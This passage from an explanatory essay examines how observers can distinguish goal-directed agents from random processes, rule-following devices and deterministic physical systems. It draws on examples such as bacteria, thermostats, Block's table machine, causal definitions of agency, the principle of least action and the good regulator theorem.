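The bacterium's drift in a gradient shows that its movements are not pure chance, but a simple rule can produce that drift, so the drift is not enough to show that the bacterium has the goal of reaching food. Berg describes an experiment in which an enzyme produced an attractant evenly throughout the liquid, so that the concentration was rising everywhere and no direction was better than any other. The cells' runs became longer in every direction. The rule "keep going while the concentration rises" predicts this, but the goal of moving towards higher concentrations does not.

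### Prey that flee at random

Many animals vary the direction in which they flee from predators, and biologists have long suspected that this works like a mixed strategy. *Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability and microhabitat preference* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) reports how unpredictable the paths of desert rodents were during simulated attacks. The measure was a form of entropy that can be negative, and higher values mean less predictable paths. One species of jerboa, a rodent that hops on two legs, scored −9.94, while four-legged jirds from the same area scored −13.91. A second jerboa species scored −12.60, which was not clearly different from the jirds. The study shows that some jerboas move more erratically, but because no real predators took part, it doesn't show that this helps them survive.

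Szopa-Comley and Ioannou (2022), in *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics*, tested whether unpredictable escapes help prey. They built robot-controlled prey that fled from predatory fish at the same angle every time or at a random angle. Fish that faced consistent prey learned to adjust their approach speed to the angle they expected. Fish that faced random prey could not do this, but they caught their prey just as quickly by approaching at a medium speed and accelerating harder in the chase, which may have used more energy. Unpredictable movement may still help prey against other predators, but an observer cannot assume that it has a purpose just because it would make sense as a tactic.

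### When more data does not help

A long record can provide overwhelming evidence against a fair coin. Suppose an experimenter switches the food between two levers at random, and an animal presses the lever with the food 90 times out of 100. Even if the animal's error rate isn't known in advance, a model that gives the animal the goal of getting food is favored over the fair coin by about 34 nats, or odds of several hundred trillion to one. A loaded coin explains the record no better than a fair one, because the food moved at random. The record establishes that the presses depend on where the food is, though a simple rule could produce them.

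No record of choices can show that a system lacks a purpose. In ordinary matching pennies, a fair coin and a perfect player each produce any given sequence of n choices with probability 1/2ⁿ. The likelihood ratio is therefore always 1, and by Bayes' rule the observer's odds stay the same however many rounds they watch. No test that uses only the choices can tell the two apart. The observer still has good reason to bet on the coin, since most things that behave like coins are not expert players, but that reason comes from prior knowledge and not from the choices.

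Changing the opponent's payoffs distinguishes an agent from a random process because it reveals part of the policy that the original record left out. The fish in the robot experiment could not do this. A live guppy that fled at equally random angles would have given them the same sequence of escapes as the robot, so they could not have learned from the angles which of the two was trying to stay alive.

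## Telling an agent from a rule-following system

The robotic prey that fled from fish at random angles followed a program, but that doesn't show that it lacked a purpose. Every system with a policy follows rules, if a rule may use the system's whole history. An observer could write even a live guppy's policy as a table, with one row for each history of inputs.

Some purposeful behaviour needs only a short table of rules. Noughts and crosses has a few thousand possible positions, so a table of perfect moves would fit in a booklet. A person's table would be far longer. Even if only two different things could happen to someone each second, the table would need 2⁶⁰ rows, more than a billion billion, just for the last second of a single minute. Since both behaviours can be written as tables, the fact that a system only follows rules does not by itself show that it is not an agent.

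### Short rules and short goals

Orseau and colleagues also tested a triangle that turns only when it faces a wall. Their rule-based forecasters had a combined log loss of 20.09 nats on this path and their goal-based forecasters 45.55, so the Bayesian comparison strongly favours a device. However, the four balloons were the only goals they included, so they did not test the goal of avoiding walls.

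Adding the goal of avoiding walls would probably not have changed the verdict. In the open, all four moves avoid the walls, so an observer who knows only the goal gives each a probability of 1/4 and has a log loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats per step. The loss falls to ln 3 ≈ 1.10 beside a wall, where three moves are safe, and to ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in a corner, where two are. An observer who has learned the turning rule predicts the exact move, with a loss near zero. This is a good reason not to say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, since that wish doesn't determine which safe move it will make. A wish detailed enough to predict every turn would only restate the rule, as "keep circling" does for the circling triangle.

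The thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and goal are about equally short. Orseau and colleagues report that Dennett considered it the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. For AlphaGo's move-proposing network, the goal is by far the shorter description, even though the network only reacts, as the triangle does. The network's rule is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numerical weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. This comparison slightly overstates the goal's advantage, because the weights determine the network's exact output, while only someone who plays Go well can use the goal to predict a move.

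### A table that holds a conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses like a person by looking up its replies in a table. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into an hour of typing. Whenever a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

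Nobody could build this machine. If the judge had just ten sensible remarks to choose from at each of 100 turns, the table would have to cover 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replied that a definition of intelligence has to classify possible machines correctly as well as actual ones.

The machine is an equally hard case for predictive accounts of agency. Anyone talking to it would predict its replies far better by attributing beliefs and desires to it than by any other practical method, and those beliefs and desires would compress the table enormously. It is therefore an agent by Dennett's definition. A critic who finds this absurd has to appeal to something other than its behaviour, such as its mechanism or history.

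### The wasp and the cricket

Changing the conditions may also reveal that a system is following rules. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she checks inside, and then pulls it in. In the nineteenth century the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away during the check. The wasp dragged it back to the entrance and went inside to check again. Fabre repeated this about forty times with the same result. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later made the story famous as an example of apparently thoughtful behaviour that is in fact a fixed routine.

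The evidence is weaker than the story suggests. In 2013, the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story back to the original studies and found that the results were mixed from the beginning. Fabre had described wasps from another colony that dragged the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Some wasps can apparently break out of the routine, but writers who used the story as an example of insect rigidity mostly left this out.

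Fabre's method was better than the legend that grew from it. He changed what happened when the wasp went in to check her burrow and watched whether she stopped checking, which he could do without knowing anything about her nervous system.

### Changing what an action leads to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of experiment into a definition. A system is an agent if it would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not meet the definition, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

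The rock is meant as a counterexample to Orseau and colleagues' method, which looks only at what a system actually does and so might attribute a goal to a system whose behavior merely happens to fit one. I doubt that the counterexample works, because "it stays where it is" describes the rock at least as briefly as any goal would. Kenton and colleagues raise a better objection, which concerns a system that makes a single yes-or-no decision. Its policy is already so short that no goal could compress it, yet the system might still change its decision if the consequences changed.

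The formal version uses a *causal graph*, a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow runs from A to B if changing A makes a difference to B while the experimenter holds every other variable fixed. In their example, a mouse on the middle one of three squares decides to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's new position (X) matches its decision with a probability of only p = 0.75. The cheese is in the right square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left one. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. The arrows run from D to X and from X to U. If the mouse decides to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

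pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it decides to go left.

Each of these variables also has a *mechanism variable*, which sets how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness p, the mechanism of U is the cheese probability q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. When an experimenter changes p or q, the change applies to every trial, so the mouse can learn about it. If q drops to 0.1, going right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that learns this will start going left. The same happens if p drops to 0.25 and q stays at 0.9. The graph therefore gains arrows to the mechanism of D from the mechanisms of X and U, which are consequences of the decision.

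Two further experiments identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse no longer has reason to respond to changes in the ice, so position mattered to it only as a means. Its response to the cheese does not depend on any later effect of getting the cheese, at least among the variables in the graph. The experimenter must also check that this response disappears when the mouse's decision no longer affects anything. This excludes changes that happen for some other reason, such as cold weather slowing a robot's motor, which would happen even if the wheels were off the ground. An arrow that passes both checks is a *terminal* arrow, and the procedure labels the variable at one end a decision and the one at the other end a utility.

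Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. One is that agents always respond optimally, which real mice do not. Another is that only decisions have terminal arrows pointing to their mechanisms, meaning that only agents adapt in this way. Because the proof assumes this, it cannot be evidence for their definition of an agent, though it is useful to someone who already accepts that definition.

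### A thermostat with a heater that cools

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room whenever it is on. If the thermostat is set to 20° and the room is at 17°, the thermostat turns the heater on. This cools the room, so the heater stays on and the room keeps getting colder. On the causal definition, the thermostat is not an agent, because although its output responds to the temperature, its rule does not respond when the effect of that output changes.

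If the designers had known about the rewired heater, they would have built a thermostat that turns it on above 20° instead. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy if actions had different effects, but the finished policy generally does not, because it no longer changes. The AlphaGo network presumably would not count either. If the rules of Go changed, the frozen network would keep proposing moves for the old game until someone retrained it.

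This may explain why people disagree about thermostats. People who see a purpose in a thermostat may be thinking of its designers' purpose, while others may be thinking only of the device, which they see as a mere mechanism. But the same explanation would apply to doorstops, and nobody argues about whether those are agents. If doors were heavier, manufacturers would make heavier doorstops, so a doorstop together with its manufacturer also passes the test.

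A commenter on the forum post announcing *Discovering Agents* objected that most readers think of agents as physical systems, and that it is strange to count a thing together with the history of its production as an agent. Including the history also means that two physically identical things can be classified differently. If a freak accident assembled an exact copy of the thermostat, the copy would control a room just as well, but it would have no designers to adapt it. And if natural selection counts as a creation process, *E. coli* together with its evolutionary history qualifies as an agent, because the bacteria would have evolved a different swimming rule if approaching food had harmed them. In that case selection did the adapting, though few people would call selection an agent.

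Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result also depends on which variables the observer includes. If the observer leaves out the mouse's decision, the procedure labels the mouse's position as a decision instead. The choice of variables can also change the number of agents. In one example, a learning program has a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring and an actor that uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed graph of the program contains two agents, one aiming for accurate estimates and the other for high ratings from the critic. A coarser graph contains a single agent that aims for reward. In another example, the procedure identifies a robot and a person who share a goal as one agent, because they violate an assumption of the proof.

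### When adapting is another rule

An engineer could make the thermostat pass on its own by adding an instruction to swap "on" and "off" if the room has moved away from the set temperature for ten minutes. When someone rewires the heater, this thermostat soon reverses its behaviour and brings the room back to 20°. It would not reverse its behaviour if the heater had no effect on the room, provided the engineer makes it ignore changes that happen whether the heater is on or off. Few people would say the added instruction makes the thermostat an agent.

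The improved thermostat has adapted its policy if "policy" means the rule that links the current temperature to the switch. If "policy" means a rule covering the whole history of inputs, it hasn't changed, because swapping after ten bad minutes was part of it from the start. In this second sense, the mouse also follows a single policy, which is to go wherever the cheese has usually been. Kenton and colleagues separate the two levels by imagining repeated trials, where the mouse can change its decision rule between trials but not during one. The comment on *Discovering Agents* objects that this boundary is unclear, since a single event can change how people make a certain kind of decision.

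A causal test carried out through the keyboard classifies Block's machine as an agent, just as the intentional stance does. A judge might tell the machine halfway through the hour that from now on "yes" means "no", and a sensible conversation partner would adjust. The machine adjusts too, because its programmers included conversations with this announcement in its table, along with responses to anything else a judge could type.

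The chess program is a hard case for a different reason. Suppose its rules are in a separate file, and someone edits the file so that the player who gets checkmated wins. The program searches through the possible moves as before, but now looks for moves that get it checkmated. Whether it has passed the test depends on whether editing the file counts as informing the program of a change or as building a different program. The distinction is easy to make for people, because we can tell them about a change without operating on them.

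### Machines that choose

Looking inside a system seems a natural way to tell whether it is an agent or a rule-follower. Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, contrasts situation-action machinery with prediction-value machinery. A passage on ArtsJournal compares a situation-action machine to a person who keeps a list of rules in a wallet and, when an important decision comes up, follows it without knowing why. A *choice machine*, which uses prediction-value machinery, predicts what would happen if it took each of its options and picks one according to how much it values those outcomes.

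In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher imagines an agent in a deterministic computer simulation with fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The agent predicts that moving one way would get it the fruit and moving the other way would take it over the edge, so it moves towards the fruit. The simulation's starting conditions had already fixed this outcome. Drescher argues that the agent still chooses, because choosing is a computation, and a computer really adds up a list of numbers even though the total was fixed in advance. The agent has to consider the fall to avoid it, even though the fall never happens.

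Most of the examples are easy to classify by this criterion. The wall-following triangle, the ordinary thermostat and Block's machine all go straight from situation to action, so they are not choice machines. A chess program that searches ahead is a choice machine. So is AlphaGo, because it combines its network with a search of possible continuations, though the network alone is not. None of the behavioural tests could exclude Block's machine without appealing to its history, but this criterion does.

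Requiring an agent to choose by predicted outcome also excludes much of what people do. According to Solway and Botvinick, research on reward-based decisions has led to the view that two systems control behaviour. A habit system stores links between stimuli and responses that past rewards have shaped, and a goal-oriented system selects actions by their anticipated outcomes. A commuter who turns left at a familiar junction without thinking is using something like the wallet list, so under this requirement people would stop being agents many times a day. It is more plausible to require only that a system be able to choose by predicted outcome when it needs to.

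Psychologists can tell the two systems apart without examining the brain. They train a rat to press a lever for a certain food, then make the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness away from the lever. They then return the rat to the lever, which now delivers no food. The rat presses less if it was pressing to get the food, but carries on if it was pressing out of habit. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, the experimenter has changed the utility and is testing whether the decision rule changes in response.

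A choice machine can be simple. One example is a thermostat that predicts the temperature ten minutes ahead for each position of its switch and picks the position that brings the temperature closer to its setting. At 19°, it might predict 20° with the heater on and 18.5° with it off. This thermostat chooses between alternatives, yet in most rooms it behaves exactly like an ordinary one. Someone who denies that thermostats are agents because they merely react would have to reconsider whether that reason applies here.

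### Reacting, remembering and adapting

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, a preprint by Kagan and colleagues, also looks at how a system processes its inputs and divides systems into three classes. In the equations below, I is the input, R is the output and ε is a random error.

- **Class I** systems react without memory: R(t) = α(t) · I(t) + ε(t). The factor α may change over time, but not because of the input.
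- **Class II** systems have internal states that carry information about past inputs, but they transform inputs by a fixed rule T: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t).
- **Class III** systems change the rule as a result of their own outputs: R(t) = Tₜ[I(t)] + ε(t), where the next rule is Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, R(t)).

Kagan and colleagues propose that a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but they do not claim that this is sufficient. They put simple reflexes in Class I and suggest that some people with blindsight may be using Class II processing when they respond to things they are not aware of seeing.

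The preprint's simulations compare a thermostat with two versions of a *memristor*, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received before. Plotted against a regularly varying input, the thermostat's output forms two fixed lines. The ordinary memristor retraces the same loop in every cycle. Its plot is a loop because the same voltage gives a different current depending on what came before. The second memristor slowly adjusts its own sensitivity and baseline, so its loop drifts from cycle to cycle, which puts this memristor in Class III. It is clearly not an agent, and according to the preprint, no learning is involved.

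The classification of thermostats is less convincing. The preprint lists on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although a bang-bang controller is one that switches fully on or fully off. Perhaps the difference is memory. A thermostat that turns on at 19° and off at 21° has to remember at 20° whether it was heating. But even the simplest on/off thermostat does not fit the equation for Class I, which lets someone who knows the rule recover the input from the output, apart from the noise. The heater could be on at either 5° or 15°, so its state does not reveal the temperature. The simulated thermostat avoids this problem only because its switch follows a clock and ignores the input, which makes it more like a timer.

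A deeper problem is that the line between Classes II and III depends on what an observer counts as a state and what as a rule. The ordinary memristor's resistance changes all the time, but Kagan and colleagues put it in Class II because the law governing those changes is fixed. The self-adjusting memristor also has a fixed law, G, which governs how its sensitivity changes. If an observer counts the sensitivity as part of the internal state, the device has memory and a fixed rule, and belongs in Class II. The same difficulty arose with the ten-minute thermostat. Kagan and colleagues criticise Abel and colleagues for making agency depend on the observer's frame of reference, but their own classes also depend on how the observer describes the system.

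The condition may also be too strict. A chess program that searches ahead but never learns from its games applies the same procedure to every position, so it cannot reach Class III. Anyone who counts it as an agent within the game has to reject the condition.

### Whether an agent needs a model

Drescher's criterion requires a system to predict outcomes, and the causal test requires it to adapt. Four thermostats show that a system can do either without the other.

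| Thermostat | Chooses by predicted outcome? | Adapts when the heater cools? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | No |
| Swaps "on" and "off" after ten bad minutes | No | Yes |
| Predicts with a fixed model of the heater | Yes | No |
| Predicts, and corrects its model when it is wrong | Yes | Yes |

The thermostat with a fixed model keeps predicting that the heater will warm the room, however cold the room gets, so having a model is not enough for adapting. Nor is a model of the world necessary for adapting to one particular change, since the thermostat that swaps its switch does this with no representation of the heater.

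*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) considers adaptation to many changes. Its ideal agent chooses optimally however an experimenter alters its surroundings, within a large family of alterations. For almost all decision problems that meet the paper's assumptions, an observer who knows the agent's policies in all these conditions can work out the causal graph, with its probabilities, for everything that affects the agent's utility. The proof mixes alterations in varying proportions and finds the point where the best decision switches. Suppose a mouse finds cheese in the right square on 70% of days, and an experimenter puts cheese in the left square on a gradually increasing share of days. A mouse that always chooses well will switch to the left when that share passes 70%, so an observer can infer from the switching point how often there is cheese on the right.

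The theorem shows that the policies contain the information, but not that the agent uses a model to produce them. A table listing the best action under every alteration would meet the theorem's conditions, and an observer could recover the same graph from it, although using the table involves no prediction. The theorem also concerns perfect choices across a whole family of alterations, while real agents adapt imperfectly and to fewer changes.

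In practice, though, the size of the table matters a lot. If a controller has a heater, a fan and a window blind, each of which may work normally or in reverse, there are eight combinations, and an engineer could write a separate set of rules for each. With 20 such devices, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. A controller with a model needs to learn only one fact per device, 20 in all, and can then compute what to do in any combination, including those its designers never considered.

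A system that copes well with many unforeseen changes is therefore very likely to have something like a model, though no behaviour could prove it. Block's machine is the exception because its programmers foresaw everything. Whether a model is part of what makes a system an agent, or only the most efficient way to behave like one, depends on whether we count that machine as an agent, and anyone who does has no reason to require a model.

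## Telling an agent from a deterministic physical system

Thermostats and Block's hypothetical conversation machine are designed for a purpose. A falling stone has no designer, but under an account of agency based only on results, it would still have the goal of reaching the ground.

Suppose someone throws a stone straight up from ground level at 10 metres per second. With gravity rounded to 10 m/s², Newton's laws give its height in metres after t seconds as

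h = 10t − 5t².

The stone climbs 5 metres in the first second and lands a second later. A graph of its height against time is a parabola.

The goal of reaching the ground predicts where a stone thrown upwards ends up but not its path, since the stone spends half the flight moving away from the ground. If the flight lasts two seconds, an observer who notes every tenth of a second whether the stone has risen or fallen will record ten rises and then ten falls. In Orseau and colleagues' agent model, with an unknown error rate, a goal that calls for falling at every step has a log loss of about 15.2 nats on this record, which is worse than the 13.9 nats from giving rising and falling equal probability each time. A forecaster who knows Newton's laws and the speed of the throw predicts all twenty observations correctly. The observer could add that the stone wants to fall but is carried upwards at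 first by its speed. Working out how long it rises would then require Newton's laws.

### The path of stationary action

Physics supplies a better candidate for the stone's goal. The *action* of a path is the body's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over time. According to the *principle of least action*, a body that travels between two fixed points in a fixed time takes a path on which the action is stationary, meaning that very small detours barely change it. Often this path has the least action. The eighteenth-century French scholar Pierre-Louis Maupertuis took an early version of the principle as evidence of a wise creator.

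To apply it to the stone, an observer specifies that the stone is on the ground at the start and again after two seconds, and asks what it does in between. Consider paths of the form h = H · t(2 − t), which peak at a height of H metres after one second. If the stone weighs 1 kilogram, the action is

S = (4/3) · H² − (40/3) · H.

The action is 0 for a stone that stays on the ground, −32 for a peak of 4 metres, −33.3 for 5 metres and −32 for 6. It is lowest for the path that peaks at exactly 5 metres, which is the path that Newton's laws give. It is as if the stone were weighing the benefit of being high up against the penalty for moving fast. That sounds much more like a goal, and it predicts every point of the curve.

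Comparing the true path with paths of every other shape shows why the two methods agree. Let η be any detour that starts and ends at zero. Adding it to the path changes the action by

−∫ (h″ + 10) · η dt + ½ ∫ (η′)² dt,

where h″ is the stone's acceleration and η′ is the rate at which the detour changes. For very small detours only the first part matters, so the action is stationary only if that part is zero for every possible detour. This requires h″ = −10 at every moment, which is Newton's law for the stone. The principle about the whole path therefore has the same content as a law about each instant, and that law does not mention where the stone will land.

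A system whose behavior can be described equally well by a local law may still have a purpose, since the circuits of a chess program also obey local laws. But the program's goal of winning is much shorter to describe than its circuits. Using the principle of least action to attribute a goal to a stone has no such advantage, because the stone's law of motion is just as short and easier to use. The principle also requires the observer to supply the time and place of landing before it gives a path, whereas we normally attribute a goal to find out where something is heading.

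The word "least" is also misleading. The second part of the expression above is never negative, so the stone's path is a minimum. But if a weight on a spring bobs up and down once every two seconds, its path has the least action only over stretches shorter than one second. Over longer stretches, some detours raise the action and others lower it, so the true path is stationary but not a minimum. If low action were the weight's goal, it would succeed for up to a second and fail over any longer period, while obeying the same law throughout.

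The principle applies equally to the particles that make up a person. Even if it described a purpose, stones and people would share that purpose, so we could not use it to tell them apart.

### Beliefs about a hidden world

Biehl and Virgo's check on a system's workings, in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, asks for more than a quantity that the system keeps low. The observer must also find beliefs in it. A POMDP, or *partially observable Markov decision process*, has five parts:

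- a set of hidden states that the world can be in
- a set of actions
- a set of sensor values
- a rule that gives the probability of each next hidden state and sensor value, depending on the current hidden state and the action
- a reward for each action in each hidden state

An agent that solves the problem never sees the hidden state. It gives each hidden state a probability, revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every action and sensor value, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards count for less.

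The candidate system is a machine whose internal state changes with each input and determines its output. To interpret it as solving a POMDP, an observer assigns a belief to each internal state. When an input moves the machine to a new state, that state's belief must be the one Bayes' rule gives. The machine's output must also be the best action for its current belief.

Biehl and Virgo construct an example from a decision problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine stores a number m between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. While m is below that threshold, an input of 1 changes it to

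15/(6m + 20) − 1/2,

so a machine that stores 0 moves to 0.25. This formula looks arbitrary until the observer reads m as the probability that the hidden state is 1 and not 2. At m = 0 the machine is then certain of state 2. It takes action 1, after which the hidden state is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The input 1 has a probability of 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2, so Bayes' rule gives

(1/2 · 1/5) / (1/2 · 1/5 + 1/2 · 3/5) = 1/4,

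the same number as the formula.

These conditions are strict, but the hidden world does not have to resemble the machine's real surroundings, because the check only tests whether the beliefs are consistent, not whether they are true.

This freedom is enough to make the stone count as an agent. We can treat its position and velocity, recorded every tenth of a second, as its internal state, its position as its output, and any gusts of wind as inputs. We can then invent a hidden world containing an imaginary stone that follows the same laws and meets the same gusts. We interpret each state of the real stone as certainty that the imaginary one has the same position and velocity. A gust changes both stones in the same way, so this belief stays consistent with Bayes' rule. If the reward is 1 for being where the imaginary stone is and 0 otherwise, the real stone always takes the best action.

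The same construction works for any deterministic machine of this kind. It shows that Biehl and Virgo's check cannot distinguish agents from stones unless something also limits the interpretations. This does not refute Biehl and Virgo, who define an agent as a system together with an interpretation and say that other definitions are possible.

### Behave exactly so, or be doomed

McGregor and colleagues consider only a system's policy, not its mechanism. They describe goals and beliefs together using a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment that gives the system sensor values and produces a success signal the system cannot see. The goal is to achieve success at least once. An observer may attribute a teleo-environment to a system if no other policy would be more likely to succeed in it.

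Every system has at least one such interpretation, because in an environment where success never happens, all policies are equally good and even a die counts as rational. A reward of zero everywhere has the same effect. A stricter requirement is that the system's policy be the only optimal one, so that the goal and beliefs fully determine what it does. McGregor and colleagues show that, for systems with finitely many inputs and outputs that act in discrete time steps, a policy can meet this requirement if and only if it is deterministic.

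Half of the result follows from averaging. A random policy is a mixture of other policies, and its chance of success is the average of theirs. One of them must do at least as well as the mixture, so the random policy cannot be the only best one.

The other half needs an environment for each deterministic policy, and the thrown stone shows how to build one. Its outputs are ten rises, ten falls and then rest. Let success have a probability of 1/2 at each step as long as every earlier output matches this sequence. After the first mismatch, success becomes impossible forever. A system that always matches will eventually succeed with probability

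1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

A system that first deviates at step n has only n chances, so its probability of success is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. This is 0.5 for a deviation at the first step and about 0.999 for one at the tenth, but it is always less than 1. The stone's behaviour is therefore the only optimal policy, and an observer may say that the stone believes it will be doomed if it moves in any other way. This argument requires the chance of success at each step to be below 1. If it were 1 at some step, the stone would be sure of success after that step, and nothing it did later would matter.

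The requirement of a unique best policy separates deterministic systems from random ones, not agents from non-agents. It groups the stone with the chess program, and a die with a perfect player of matching pennies.

Requiring the beliefs to change rationally over time does not rule out any interpretation that fits a system at the start. McGregor and colleagues show that if a policy is the best one for a teleo-environment, then whatever happens next, the rest of the policy is the best one for an updated version of that environment, so the interpretation can be continued consistently. The update follows Bayes' rule, but with the extra assumption that success has not yet happened. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system has already succeeded, in which case action A would bring a second success, and a 10% chance that it has not, in which case only action B will help. Since only the first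 success counts, the system should choose B.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, which contains the proofs, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) say their work casts doubt on whether agents can in principle be distinguished from non-agents by checking if their behaviour is optimal for some task. This is a problem for any test based only on whether a suitable goal exists, but less of a problem for one that compares descriptions, such as Orseau and colleagues'. The teleo-environment built for the stone has to contain the stone's whole policy, so it is always longer than the policy alone and predicts nothing more. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet determine which attributions are better or more natural, and suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality.

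In McGregor and colleagues' version of bounded rationality, a system only has to do as well as possible among the policies available to it. Suppose a driver needs the second of two identical motorway exits and cannot remember whether one has already gone by. A driver who always turns off takes the wrong exit, and one who never does misses both. Turning off with a probability of 1/2 at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, the best a driver without memory can do. So when memory is limited, the only optimal policy can be a random one. However, they also show that if the limit leaves all deterministic policies available, it does not change which systems count as agents. A limit on memory or computation therefore helps to tell agents from deterministic systems only if it excludes some deterministic policies, and it is unlikely to exclude the stone's simple motion.

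### Regulators that must have a model

The thermostat seems to differ from the stone in that it controls something, namely temperature. The cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If that were true, control would be evidence of something like belief.

They proved something narrower. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates the theorem as the claim that, among the regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, the simplest must be a *homomorphic image* of the system, which is roughly a coarse copy of it. For example, if a greenhouse can be cold, mild, warm or hot, and a controller closes the vent in the first two cases and opens it in the others, the controller's two states are a coarse copy of the greenhouse's four. The theorem assumes that the regulator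 has access to the system's full state. It does not cover regulators that are more complicated than necessary, such as one that tosses a coin to choose between two equally good vents.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, including those that sense only part of their surroundings. To do so, they redefine "model" so that a regulator has one if an observer can consistently attribute beliefs to it.

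The theorem applies to deterministic systems that change in discrete time steps. An observer chooses a *good set*, the combinations of regulator and environment states that count as success. The regulator is good if the observer can find a *regulating set* inside the good set, meaning a nonempty set of combinations that the two systems never leave once they are in it. The belief assigned to a regulator state is the set of environment states that occur with it in the regulating set.

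A thermostat shows how this works. Suppose that a room warms by one degree in each step if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then reads the temperature. It switches the heater off at 21° and on at 19°, and changes nothing at 20°. The good set is any temperature from 19° to 21°. Starting with the heater on at 19°, the system goes through four combinations and returns to the first:

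on at 19° → on at 20° → off at 21° → off at 20° → on at 19°.

These four form a regulating set. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19° or 20°, and when the heater is off, 20° or 21°. The beliefs also update correctly. If the room is at 19° or 20° with the heater on, it must next reach 20° or 21°. If the sensor then reads 21°, the heater goes off, and the new belief, "20° or 21°", includes the true temperature. This belief is less precise than it could be, but the theorem allows a system to forget information.

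Virgo and colleagues point out that a doorstop also satisfies the theorem. It has only one state, so its belief about the door is always the same, however complicated the door's movements are. The theorem lets us attribute a model to it, but only a trivial one. The same is true of a stone lying on the ground. A detective whose state changes with every clue is at the other extreme. Virgo and colleagues think most interesting cases are somewhere in between, depending on how *intertwined* a system is with its surroundings, but they do not offer a way to measure this.

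The theorem also cannot show which of the two systems is the agent. Virgo and colleagues note that their definition of regulation treats the two almost symmetrically. The four combinations in the thermostat example also work with the roles reversed, so that a room at 19° "believes" the heater is on and a room at 21° "believes" it is off. People call the thermostat, rather than the room, the regulator because they know what the thermostat is for.

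### The Watt governor

Philosophers have argued for decades about the Watt governor, a mechanical regulator with no sensor, memory or program. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes how it keeps a steam engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two metal balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

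In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example of control without representations. A computer doing the same job would measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate a correction, whereas the governor has only parts that push on one another.

Yet the angle of the arms does carry information about the speed. At a steady speed, the angle θ from the vertical satisfies

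cos θ = g / (ω² · L),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, L is the length of the arm and ω is the speed of rotation. Half-metre arms hang at about 44° when the spindle turns 50 times a minute and at about 60° when it turns 60 times. An observer can therefore treat the angle as the governor's estimate of the speed, and the movement of the valve as an action that brings the speed closer to what the governor expects.

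In 2020, Manuel Baltieri and colleagues used the *free energy principle*, a theory in which systems that persist behave as if they were reducing the errors in their predictions, to describe the governor as performing inference. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) accepts this description but distinguishes *being* a model from *having* one. From an observer's point of view, the governor is a model of its engine. A brain may have a model that it uses to make predictions, which may allow it to imagine things that are not there.

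The same commentary suggests that attributing a model to a system is justified if it leads to new, testable predictions. The governor does badly by this standard, because anyone who knows the equation for the arms can already predict what happens when the load on the engine changes. Calling the angle an estimate adds nothing, just as attributing a belief to Dennett's lectern added nothing. But the lectern's "belief" never changes, while the governor's changes with its surroundings and affects what it does next.

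### Agency relative to a frame

In each of these interpretations, an observer chose the system's boundary, its goal or the world it was supposed to have beliefs about. Abel and colleagues conclude that such choices are unavoidable and that any measurement of agency is relative to a *reference frame*, a set of choices, one for each of their four conditions (boundary, source of action, goal and adaptation).

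They illustrate the boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick in someone's hand, which may be part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. They illustrate the source of action by comparing a bird that flaps its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The bird's movement seems to come from the bird and the wall's from the ball, but whether a causal analysis gives the same result depends on which variables the observer includes.

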